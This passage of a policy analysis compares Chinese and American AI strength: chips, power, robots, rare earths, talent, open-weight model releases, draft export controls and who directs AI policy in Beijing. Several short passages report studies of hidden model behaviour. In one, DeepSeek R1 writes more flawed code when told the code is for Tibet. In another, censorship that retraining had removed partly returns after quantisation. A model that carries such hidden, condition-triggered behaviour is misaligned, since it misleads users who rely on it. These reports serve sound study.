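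Getting the chips would be far harder. The 833 systems contain 320,000 Ascends, equal to 40 per cent of all the AI chips Huawei made in 2025. All 800,000 of that year's chips would draw only about 1.2 gigawatts, so China could already power many times more Ascends than Huawei can make. Cheap electricity makes up for each chip's inefficiency, but it doesn't increase the supply of logic dies or high-bandwidth memory.

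An electricity shortage among American companies could still help China, but it is more likely to slow the growth of the American lead than to erase it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company risked having chips it could not plug in. But the United States has five or six times as much usable compute as China, so American companies would have to leave at least four-fifths of it switched off for the two countries to be level. They can also build data centres in other countries with spare power.

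### Empty data centres in the west

In early 2022 Beijing launched "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a programme to build data centres in the western provinces. Most Chinese users live in the east, but the west has more energy and a cooler climate. The Washington Examiner's *Energy, infrastructure, and America's hidden arms race with China* calls the plan "highly rational".

Local officials then built too much. Shaanxi, which was not one of the programme's chosen sites, built 22 large data centres and three industrial parks in the hope of becoming one, according to The Strategist, ASPI's commentary site. Many of China's data centres are now partly idle. RAND also criticises the distribution of chips among companies as inefficient. Beijing is building a National Integrated Computing Network to pool the capacity of public and private data centres. Pooling should help with inference, since different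 data centres can handle different requests. It would help much less with training a large model, because that requires thousands of similar chips to exchange data constantly.

The grid is another limit, because yearly totals don't show whether power is available at a given moment. Wang Zesen, of a State Grid research institute, says in Global Neighbours' *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* that the core issue for grid operators is "instantaneous power". A solar farm may generate enough over a year to supply a data centre, but the data centre also runs at night. China therefore needs transmission lines, batteries and coal plants as well as solar panels. It has the money and the builders for all of them, so the grid will probably delay China but not block it for long.

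### Two million robots

Chinese factories had 2,027,000 industrial robots in 2024, twice as many as three years earlier, according to *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. They installed 295,000 that year, 54 per cent of the world total, and Chinese makers outsold foreign ones in China for the first time. American factories installed 38,000 in 2025, up 11 per cent, according to the IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

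Before the full count for 2025 came out, IFR estimated that China had installed about ten times as many robots that year as the United States. The true ratio may be somewhat lower. A ratio of ten would put China's installations at around 380,000 of the more than 600,000 that IFR (2026) counts worldwide. China's installations would then have grown by 85,000 and the world's by only about 60,000, so total installations outside China would have fallen.

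China's totals are large partly because it has so many factories. The United States has 323 robots per 10,000 employees and ranks eighth in the world, while China has 193 and ranks nineteenth, according to IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany*. IFR's 2024 report put China's density at 470. The new figure uses employment data from China's economic census, which shows over 100 million people working in manufacturing.

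Most of these machines are mechanical arms that repeat a fixed movement. Humanoid robots, which might one day do varied work, are still rare. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoids, 81,000 four-legged robots and 16 million drones in 2025. Chinese companies made most of the humanoids, while the best-known American makers, Tesla and Figure, shipped a few hundred at most. China's Unitree has about 40 per cent of the market for four-legged robots, and Chinese makers have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90 per cent. DJI, in Shenzhen, makes most of the world's civilian drones.

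China can also expand production faster. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory takes as little as six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although an American company could convert a car plant in six to ten months. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world now makes enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Japanese companies have led this market, but Chinese companies are expanding into it and can improve designs faster because their suppliers, assemblers and customers work close together.

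None of this replaces AI chips. Robots give Chinese AI companies customers and data about physical work, but intelligent robots need models to control them, so using more of them increases demand for compute. Denain and Rivière also find that most humanoids can't yet do much useful work, and that people buy them mainly for research or marketing.

### Trading magnets for chips

These industries support each other because they share batteries, motors and power electronics, so a country that is good at making one product can move fairly easily into the next. In *The Electrotech Stack at Risk* (2026), the transcript of an event held by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, a speaker said that "a smartphone is a solar panel is an EV is a drone", apart from a few ingredients, and warned that China is ahead in many of these industries.

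China makes more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion battery cells. It also refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, and makes an even larger share of the magnets, which robots, drones and electric cars need. USCC's *Power Surge* (2025) attributes China's rapid growth in electrical equipment to industrial policy rather than market demand, and warns that other countries' dependence on this equipment gives Beijing leverage.

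Beijing used that leverage in April 2025, when it responded to American tariffs by requiring licences for exports of several rare earths and magnets. Within weeks some foreign carmakers had to stop production lines. In July Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of a deal over magnets. Rare earths are therefore the one Chinese strength that has directly helped China obtain chips.

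This has had only limited success. Washington kept its ban on Nvidia's best chips throughout, and it introduced the rule on remote access in November 2026 despite the risk of retaliation. Using the threat also weakens it, because Chinese export controls encourage projects that compete with Chinese suppliers, much as American controls encourage Huawei. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in the American mining company MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price, so that it could build a magnet factory without being undercut by Chinese competitors.

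### The industrial explosion

China's factories could matter far more if AI learned to direct physical work. Today a country that builds more factories has to find people to run them. If AI could manage the work and robots could do it, the factories could make more robots, which could build more factories. Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, calls this an "industrial explosion".

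Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether this could make one country dominant without a war. In its simplest model, an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. Output after time *t* is Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is initial output and *k* is a constant. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 per cent of world output and another with 40 per cent, and they neither trade nor copy each other. When the larger bloc has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown 2.5-fold, and the ratio of their outputs has risen from 1.5 to 6. The ratio reaches 51 when the larger has grown a hundredfold.

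A country would need more than half of world output to do this alone, because otherwise the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, and more than half together with its allies. Forethought thinks China could pass half if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-out. It points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution.

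Forethought considers the strongest objection to its argument to be that followers can copy the leader by buying new machines, taking them apart and learning from them. To stop this, a leader would have to forbid its own companies from making profitable sales. The Party might find it easier than Washington to give such an order. But China has grown strong by selling to everyone, so it would have to give up much of the trade that supports its factories. Forethought calls its conclusions speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

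In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance, a possibility closer to China's situation. A government that can take land, override local objections and direct savings into construction could have an advantage once growth depends on how fast people can build.

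The head start the United States would need depends on how quickly an automated economy could grow. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses data on American industry to argue that output could double roughly every year. Suppose both economies double every *T* months once they have the necessary AI, and China starts with *R* times as much industry. An American head start of *T* × log₂ *R* months would then make them equal. The required head start varies a great deal with how one measures industry.

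| Measure of industry | China relative to the US | Head start needed, doubling every 12 months | Head start needed, doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added by manufacturing | 1.6 times | 8 months | 4 months |
| Electricity generated | 2.3 times | 14 months | 7 months |
| Industrial robots installed in 2024 | 8.6 times | 37 months | 19 months |

If output doubles every year, the eight-month lag that CAISI found would almost exactly cancel China's industrial advantage as measured by value added, and the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants would more than cancel it. If the advantage is measured by robots, even 24 months would not be enough. Value added is probably the better guide to a whole economy, because a robot count ignores everything else a factory needs, but value added may understate China's advantage in the heavy industries that would build the robots.

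The calculation leaves out two factors with opposite effects. China builds factories faster, so its output might double in less time. But the AI that manages the factories needs compute, and China has perhaps a fifth as much. A chip shortage could therefore leave many of its robots without good enough software, unless AI first helped Chinese engineers solve their problems with lithography and memory.

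The whole argument also depends on AI that doesn't exist yet, and even with that AI, the robots would take years to make. Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They think the world could then clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Three million is less than 3 per cent of the number of workers in Chinese manufacturing. Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out robots that build other robots, which could speed up production considerably after the first few years.

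If growth did become that fast, the contest might move into space, where the United States is far ahead. A Forethought podcast episode (2026) discusses whether SpaceX might make up for a Chinese industrial lead on Earth. The company could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service.

### Where the researchers go

Researchers are China's closest thing to a substitute for chips because they can find methods that need less compute. A method that cut the compute needed for training to a fifth would offset a fivefold deficit in compute while it stayed secret.

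In June 2026, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution updated their study of where DeepSeek's researchers had studied and worked. The update covers 356 researchers credited on the company's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 145, or 53.5 per cent, had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent ended up in China. The 80 with an American affiliation were the most cited group. The original 2025 study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that 63 per cent of the researchers with American ties had spent just one year in the United States.

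The finding about home-grown researchers is solid, and it means the United States could not have stopped DeepSeek by closing its universities to Chinese students. Foreign experience may still matter among DeepSeek's top researchers, since only 10 of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers never left China.

The finding about people who return is much weaker evidence of a general flow to China. Johnston and Zegart start with people who worked for a Chinese company, so many of the people in their sample live in China. A Chinese researcher who stayed at OpenAI would not appear in it. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, avoided this problem by starting with 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. Of those, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

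MacroPolo, another think tank, looked more broadly at researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Forty-seven per cent had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent in 2019. But 42 per cent worked in the United States and only 28 per cent in China. China therefore trained many more leading researchers than it employed, although the share working there had risen from 11 per cent in 2019.

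Well-known researchers have recently moved in both directions between the United States and China. In 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist. When Meta set up a superintelligence laboratory that summer, seven of its first eleven recruits were originally from China. A different researcher, also named Yao Shunyu, left Anthropic for Google, citing Anthropic's statements about China as one reason.

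Government policy could shift the balance further towards China. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new visas for skilled workers, and the next month China introduced a visa for young scientists. The White House's order of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's own non-citizen employees from the company's latest models, giving foreigners another reason to doubt that they have a future in American laboratories. But Beijing restricts the travel of some AI researchers, which puts off some people it wants to keep.

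Researchers can reduce the effect of the chip deficit but not eliminate it, because their experiments need chips. They may also become less valuable once models do most of the research. China's factories would become more valuable at about the same time, but only if Chinese companies had AI good enough to use in them.

### If AI progress slows

China's physical strengths would also matter more if AI stopped improving quickly. Most companies would then have access to models of about the same quality, and a country would gain mainly by using them well. China has more factories to use them in, more robots to connect to them and enough electricity for both. The 15th five-year plan already puts robots at the centre of the country's industry and steers AI research towards physical uses, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Robots could also replace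 some of the workers China will lose as its population ages. The main obstacle would be that Chinese companies are slow to adopt software.

A slowdown would give Huawei and CXMT time to catch up as well. Cheap electricity would then become more useful, since China could power large numbers of its own chips even if they were somewhat inefficient. China's leverage from rare earths would shrink over the same period, because ten years is long enough for other countries to open mines and build magnet factories.

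## Chinese open-weight models and what their release reveals

Beijing requires foreigners to wait for a licence to buy Chinese rare-earth magnets, but for years it has let Chinese companies release AI models that almost anyone can download. A government that wanted a monopoly on powerful AI would have good reason to stop these releases, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. The releases therefore seem to be evidence against the first premise, that the Party wants dominance abroad, but they are much weaker evidence if the companies had their own reasons to publish, or if Beijing only allows the release of models that trail the best.

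### What the companies publish

| Company | Model | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Smaller Qwen models | Open | Mostly Apache 2.0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | Closed | Paid access only |
| DeepSeek | R1 (January 2025) | Open | MIT |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Open | Moonshot's own licence |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2-Flash (December 2025) | Open | MIT |

The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences allow almost any use, including commercial use, without payment. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3.1 Pro are stricter. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, anyone may use, alter and redistribute the model, but a company that sells access to it and bills more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement. Very large products must also display the model's name. Moonshot's K2, from 2025, had only the naming rule. Alibaba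 may also be tightening its terms. TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) describes a plan to take a share of revenue from large commercial users.

Even the open models are only partly open. The companies publish the weights but usually withhold the training data and code, so outsiders can run and change a model but can't rebuild it.

### Counting foreign users

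Jordamøn (2026) reports in *The open-source runway* that Alibaba's Qwen had passed a billion downloads on Hugging Face by January 2026, and that other developers had built 113,000 variations on it. Thorbecke writes in *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI* that Qwen accounts for more than half of all downloads of open models worldwide. It was still the most downloaded open model in August, according to China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026).

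Downloads are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, so a test system that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers adds one. The totals also include downloads by users in China.

A partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that, among companies pitching to the firm that use open models, about 80 per cent use Chinese ones. Jordamøn misreports this popular figure as 80 per cent of all American start-ups. If a quarter of the companies pitching to the firm used open models, the share of all pitching companies using Chinese ones would be 20 per cent.

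Traffic is a better guide. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, published a study with Andreessen Horowitz in December 2025 that covered about 100 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Chinese open models averaged about 13 per cent of weekly traffic over a year and came close to 30 per cent in some weeks. But OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch models and watch prices, and its data exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or run Qwen on their own machines.

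Thorbecke names two important users of Chinese open-weight models: Singapore's government AI projects, which build on Qwen, and the American programming start-up Cursor, which admitted in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

### Four explanations

Companies that are behind have good commercial reasons to publish their models. Customers who run a model on their own chips don't use its developer's computing power, which matters a great deal to Chinese companies, and they don't have to send their data to China. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, said in a 2024 interview that a company with a leading model would probably be unwise to publish it, and that laggards were the ones likely to do so. Moonshot began publishing its flagship models in 2025, after DeepSeek's success. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, also argued for closed models in 2024, but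 Baidu published the weights of its own models in 2025.

DeepSeek fits this explanation least well. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that a closed model gives only temporary protection, and that publishing was more a cultural act than a commercial one because it earns respect and attracts talented people. A hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's early work, so the company had less need to make money from its models. But recruitment is a practical benefit, and founders have an incentive to describe their strategy as generous.

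The Chinese state has encouraged open-source development, but ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* finds that hardly any funding has followed. The 2017 national plan listed "open source" among its basic principles, and the AI+ plan of 2025 encouraged universities to give students credit for open-source work. The 15th five-year plan has a line on building open-source systems, but ChinaTalk notes that the line does not mention AI. The timing also weighs against the view that Beijing designed the strategy. Alibaba was publishing Qwen in 2023, and officials became much more enthusiastic after DeepSeek had made open models a national success.

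Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai is the best textual evidence for this explanation, because he called on countries to encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading that line alone. Xi said next that AI must remain secure and controllable, and Webster traces the pairing to a 2014 speech in which Xi made security a precondition of development. Xi had therefore left himself room to restrict the models he was praising.

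Of the possible reasons for releasing open-weight models, a bid for influence abroad would best support the claim that the Party seeks dominance. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission argued in March 2026 that free models attract developers, who then become tied to Chinese cloud services. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has similarly told investors that developers who run open Qwen models locally also need cloud computing for larger work. But Wu was explaining how Alibaba makes money, and an open licence does not require developers abroad to rent Alibaba's computers instead of Amazon's.

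Open-weight models also give Beijing little to withhold. A foreign company that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it after a dispute with China. It would lose only the next version. That loss could hurt within a year if models keep improving quickly, but the company could switch to another developer's model far more easily than a carmaker can replace Chinese rare-earth magnets. A closed Chinese model accessed over the internet would give Beijing more leverage, since its owner could cut customers off.

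That leaves the possibility that Beijing had no strategy and did not object. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, written in July 2026, notes that the government already had the legal power to limit open releases and had not used it, so officials evidently did not think the risks serious enough to use it. In April, Alibaba kept its best model closed while DeepSeek and Moonshot published theirs, which would be odd if Beijing had been giving all three the same instructions.

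Up to mid-2026, Chinese companies released open-weight models mostly to catch up commercially, and the state approved and then took some of the credit. Some officials surely liked the influence the releases brought, but they did not have to plan it, and there is little sign that they paid for it.

### Politics inside the weights

Chinese models repeat some of the Party's views even when they are used abroad. In September 2025 the US government's CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and found that they repeated inaccurate or misleading Party narratives about four times as often as the American models it used for comparison. CAISI itself decided what counted as misleading, and the US government is at odds with Beijing, so independent tests are useful for checking the result.

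Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton ran a larger study, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026. They asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in Chinese and in English, and repeated each question 100 times. DeepSeek refused to answer 36 per cent of the time and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, against less than 3 per cent for OpenAI's and Meta's models. The gap between Chinese and American models was larger than the gap between the two languages, so censored Chinese text in the training data is unlikely to be the whole cause. The companies probably trained the models to avoid these subjects.

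The bias can also affect non-political work. The security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek's R1 to write programs and found serious flaws in 19 per cent of them. When it told R1 that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27 per cent. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an unintended effect of R1's political training.

Users can remove much of the bias by retraining the model. In February 2025 Perplexity chose about 300 subjects that it knew China censored, collected 40,000 prompts about them and retrained R1 to answer them. In the company's own tests, the retrained model almost never avoided a question and was as good at mathematics as the original.

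Can Rager and three colleagues tested how well such a change lasts in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025). They used smaller models based on Meta's Llama, one of which DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. That model had learned the Party's line along with R1's reasoning, even though Llama is American. Perplexity's retrained version answered freely, but some of the refusals came back when the researchers stored its weights as 8-bit numbers to save memory. Deliberate retraining therefore works but doesn't remove all of the bias, and a company that retrains a Chinese model only to improve its coding probably leaves most of the bias in place.

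This censorship does not require a plan to influence foreigners. Since 2023 China's rules on generative AI have required companies that serve the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values", and publishing the same weights everywhere is cheaper than training a second, less censored model for export. CAISI's test of Kimi K2 Thinking supports this reading. CAISI found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic, the opposite of what one would expect if the aim were foreign propaganda. Still, a student in Nairobi who asks a Chinese model about Tiananmen Square may get the Party's answer, even if no one intended it.

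### The strongest models close

Alibaba began withholding the weights of its best language models in September 2025 with Qwen3-Max. In one week in spring 2026 it released three more closed models, and Z.ai kept its GLM-5-Turbo closed at about the same time. ByteDance's and Kuaishou's leading video models were also closed.

The main reason was money. ChinaTalk reports that Gulf investors had put roughly $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), compared with about $15 billion for Anthropic and OpenAI. Alibaba is richer, but its shareholders want a return, and it aims for $100 billion a year in cloud revenue within five years. Kenh14's *Nội chiến thượng tầng Alibaba trước sức ép TikTok*, citing the Financial Times, describes a dispute between Qwen's researchers, who wanted a worldwide developer community, and managers who wanted customers to pay for every token. Lin Junyang, Qwen's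 technical leader and the strongest advocate of open source, left.

The latest closure is harder to interpret. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without open weights on 16 November 2026, a month after the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on large models. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts it with earlier Qwen flagships whose weights were open. Alibaba had apparently resumed publishing the weights of some of its largest models over the summer, so the proposed rules may have led it to stop again.

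However, they did not force it to. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot put its flagship on Hugging Face on 4 November. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion weights, more than Qwen4-Max's 2.4 trillion, and Moonshot had promised to publish it a week after the ministry's announcement. Two companies regulated by Beijing, with models of similar size, made opposite choices within two weeks. The obvious difference between them is that Alibaba has a large cloud business to protect.

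Both companies limited the hacking abilities of the models they published. Alibaba removed training data that would have made Qwen4-Max better at attacking computer systems but kept the data on finding and repairing flaws. Moonshot says that its published model solves 81 per cent of the problems in a difficult hacking test, against 90.5 per cent for an unrestricted version, so it fails twice as often. Luz Ding and Mark Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent weakened its Hy4 model in the same way. The companies had their own reasons to worry, since hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, but the timing suggests that they were also responding to the ministry.

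### Beijing's draft rules

The ministry had been preparing for some months. In July 2026, Reuters reported that it had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. They also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, and alarm over Anthropic's Mythos was one of the motives, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

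On 16 October the Commerce and Science Ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue that Beijing uses to restrict exports of know-how. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) explains the test for large models. A company would need a licence to export a model's weights or other core technology if the model took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures. The largest Chinese training runs reach about a fifth of the first threshold. Only four Chinese models had passed the second by 20 October, and the third is so vague that it could cover a model merely for being very efficient to train.

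However, the draft does not cover technology that is already public, and the ministry has promised automatic licences for open-source exports. The draft also exempts foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or an app. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal cautions that companies cannot rely on these exemptions until the final version appears. The comment period closed on 15 November, and so far only a duty to register exports in advance is in force. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports, citing an account linked to state television, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October.

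A ministry spokesperson quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) justified the export controls by citing attacks on critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control. Analysts in the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) stressed the need to stop core technology from leaving the country. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing mainly wants to show that it could cut off the supply.

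### What an order to close would reveal

When Alibaba closes a model to earn more from it, the decision is evidence about Alibaba's motives rather than the Party's. An order from Beijing to keep models closed would be much better evidence about the Party. It would override companies such as Moonshot that want to publish their models, and China would lose foreign users and goodwill that Xi says he values, so officials would have to want something else more.

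They might want safety or an advantage, and an order could serve both, but its details would help to show which they wanted. A government concerned with safety would restrict models that can break into networks or help make a pathogen, but not models that are merely good at translation or accounting. A government seeking an advantage would restrict the best models of every kind and give the full versions to its army and security services. The October draft has elements of each. It bans exports of tools that write malicious code above a certain standard, but its top-ten rule is not necessarily tied to danger.

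Even the top-ten rule is weaker evidence than it looks, because the United States has issued a similar rule, and few people would say that it proved by itself an American plan to dominate the world. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that Beijing has now borrowed. The rule exempted open models. The Trump administration withdrew it four months later.

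Timing would reveal more than wording. Yang said that a company that is behind gives up little by publishing, and the same is true of a government whose companies are months behind. A Party seeking global dominance could tolerate every release so far and still close the models as soon as one took the lead. The open releases of 2023 to 2026 are therefore only slight evidence against that aim.

Kimi K3.1 Pro may be the first release that tests this. Moonshot reports that its model scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming and computer work, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 per cent and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Alibaba's charts show Kimi K3.1 well ahead of Opus 5.5, at 67.2 against 59.6. Companies choose their own tests, and CAISI found DeepSeek further behind than DeepSeek had claimed. But if outside testers confirm that Moonshot has caught up, Beijing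 will have let a company give away a model as good as almost any the Americans sell, less than three weeks after proposing a rule that could have stopped it. A government that wanted to keep decisive AI for itself would be unlikely to allow that unless it thought such models were still far from decisive.

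## Who decides on AI in Beijing

The Commerce and Science Ministries proposed the October export rules, but neither runs China's AI policy. Party commissions, a planning agency, an internet regulator and several ministries share that work. The fourth premise requires someone at the top who can direct all of these bodies and the private laboratories.

### Commissions, ministries and an unannounced coordinator

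Sheehan's 2026 guide for American negotiators is also a good overview of the civilian bureaucracy. These are the most important bodies in that bureaucracy.

| Body | Senior leader | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Central Science and Technology Commission (a Party body whose office is the Science Ministry) | Ding Xuexiang | Research strategy, money for major national projects, work on technologies that foreigners could cut off |
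| Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (a Party body whose office is the Cyberspace Administration) | Cai Qi | Binding rules on AI, registration and testing of models |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | He Lifeng and Ding Xuexiang, among others | Coordination between ministries, the AI+ plan, computing infrastructure |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Zhang Guoqing | Industrial uses, technical standards |
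| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Wang Yi | International talks on AI governance |
| Ministry of State Security | Chen Yixin | Foreign intelligence, tests for security flaws |

The Cyberspace Administration has the most direct power over companies, because it wrote most of the binding rules and set up the system under which developers register and test models before release. For years it checked models mainly for politically unwelcome answers. Since about 2024 it has also addressed AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of agents, and in 2025 two bodies under it published a framework that covers loss of human control. Xi chaired the commission above it before passing the post to Cai, his chief of staff and a member of the Standing Committee.

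The NDRC, China's economic planning agency, had little to do with AI policy until ChatGPT alarmed the leadership. The leaders then apparently gave it the job of coordinating the other ministries, but never announced this. Sheehan has heard that one of its vice-chairs leads a cross-government working group, but he can't confirm it and doesn't know how well the coordination works. Since mid-2023 the NDRC has been listed second among the signatories of important AI rules, which is the visible evidence of its coordinating role.

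The Party revived the science commission in 2023. Cheung (2025), in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, sees this as a return to a Cold War arrangement, in which a similar commission at the top of the Party oversaw the nuclear weapons, missile and satellite programmes. The precedent is encouraging for Beijing, since China tested an atomic bomb in 1964, two years after the older commission began work, but those programmes belonged to the state from the start. State-owned enterprises also lead the two dozen innovation consortia that Cheung describes, with private companies only as members. Ding has no comparable chain of command over DeepSeek or Moonshot, which are private.

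The agencies also compete. In 2024 they argued over which of them would own a Chinese AI safety institute. Beijing settled the dispute by creating an association of existing organisations, which is formally outside the government but reportedly under the NDRC. It is unclear whether the association has any power that its members lacked.

Outsiders know least about what happens when these bodies disagree. Nobody has published an account of how Ding's and Cai's commissions settle disputes, which questions go up to Xi, or who would decide that one laboratory should get Huawei's whole output. Sheehan calls parts of his account informed speculation.

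### Who speaks to the Americans

In 2024 the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side in the only AI talks with the Biden administration. Economic officials took over in 2026. Trump and Xi agreed in May to open a new dialogue, and its first session took place in September during a round of trade talks, according to a Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). 聯合新聞網 reports that He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, chaired the session. He Lifeng is a vice-premier who used to run the NDRC and has known Xi since the 1980s.

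Xi visited Washington a few days later. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold the next round of talks in November. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept writing "artificial intelligence". 华尔街见闻, a financial news site, reports that on 8 October a journalist asked the ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokeswoman told him to ask the responsible department, which was evidently not the foreign ministry.

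Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题* summarises the agenda that Chinese negotiators described to a social media account run by state television. They wanted a shared definition of a major risk, and rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it fails to. Bessent's list was similar and included agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) reports that in November he added the exchange of standards for testing models. He Lifeng would need the Cyberspace Administration for that exchange, and Sheehan doubts that it has much experience discussing technical matters with foreign officials.

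In Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi calls for China and the United States to discuss AI rules that would apply worldwide. Trump had already said in September that he did not want to govern AI with Xi, because this would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead.

Trump and Xi made the most serious commitment when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes and to bar AI from taking major military action by itself, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. None of the written statements released after the meeting mentions this agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out, so outsiders have only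 Bessent's word for what Xi promised. 聯合新聞網 reported that the next round of the dialogue would be on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. The leaders are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

He Lifeng's role shows that Xi trusts him to bargain with Washington, but not that he can give orders to the regulator or the laboratories. The incident channel could reveal more about who can. Paul Triolo points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. To warn Washington promptly about a Chinese agent that had escaped its developers' control, Beijing would have to know what its laboratories were doing.

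### How the Party reaches private laboratories

Chinese law allows the Party to organise inside nearly every sizeable company. The Party's constitution requires a branch wherever three or more members work, and the version of the Company Law that took effect in July 2024 obliges companies to provide the conditions for one. In a state-owned company, the Party organisation discusses major business decisions before managers take them. In a private company, it has the weaker formal role of seeing that the company follows the law and Party policy, though it may still have considerable influence. In 2018 ByteDance's Party secretary, who was also a vice-president of the company, promised that its algorithms would follow the correct political direction.

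The state can also buy a very small stake that comes with special rights. In 2021 an investment company backed by the Cyberspace Administration's fund bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of three board seats. State funds have since bought similar stakes in units of Alibaba and Tencent. These stakes mostly concern news and video, whose content the Party cares about. AI developers more often receive state money as ordinary investment. For example, funds owned by several cities invested in Z.ai in 2025. Those cities want jobs and returns, and their aims may differ from Xi's.

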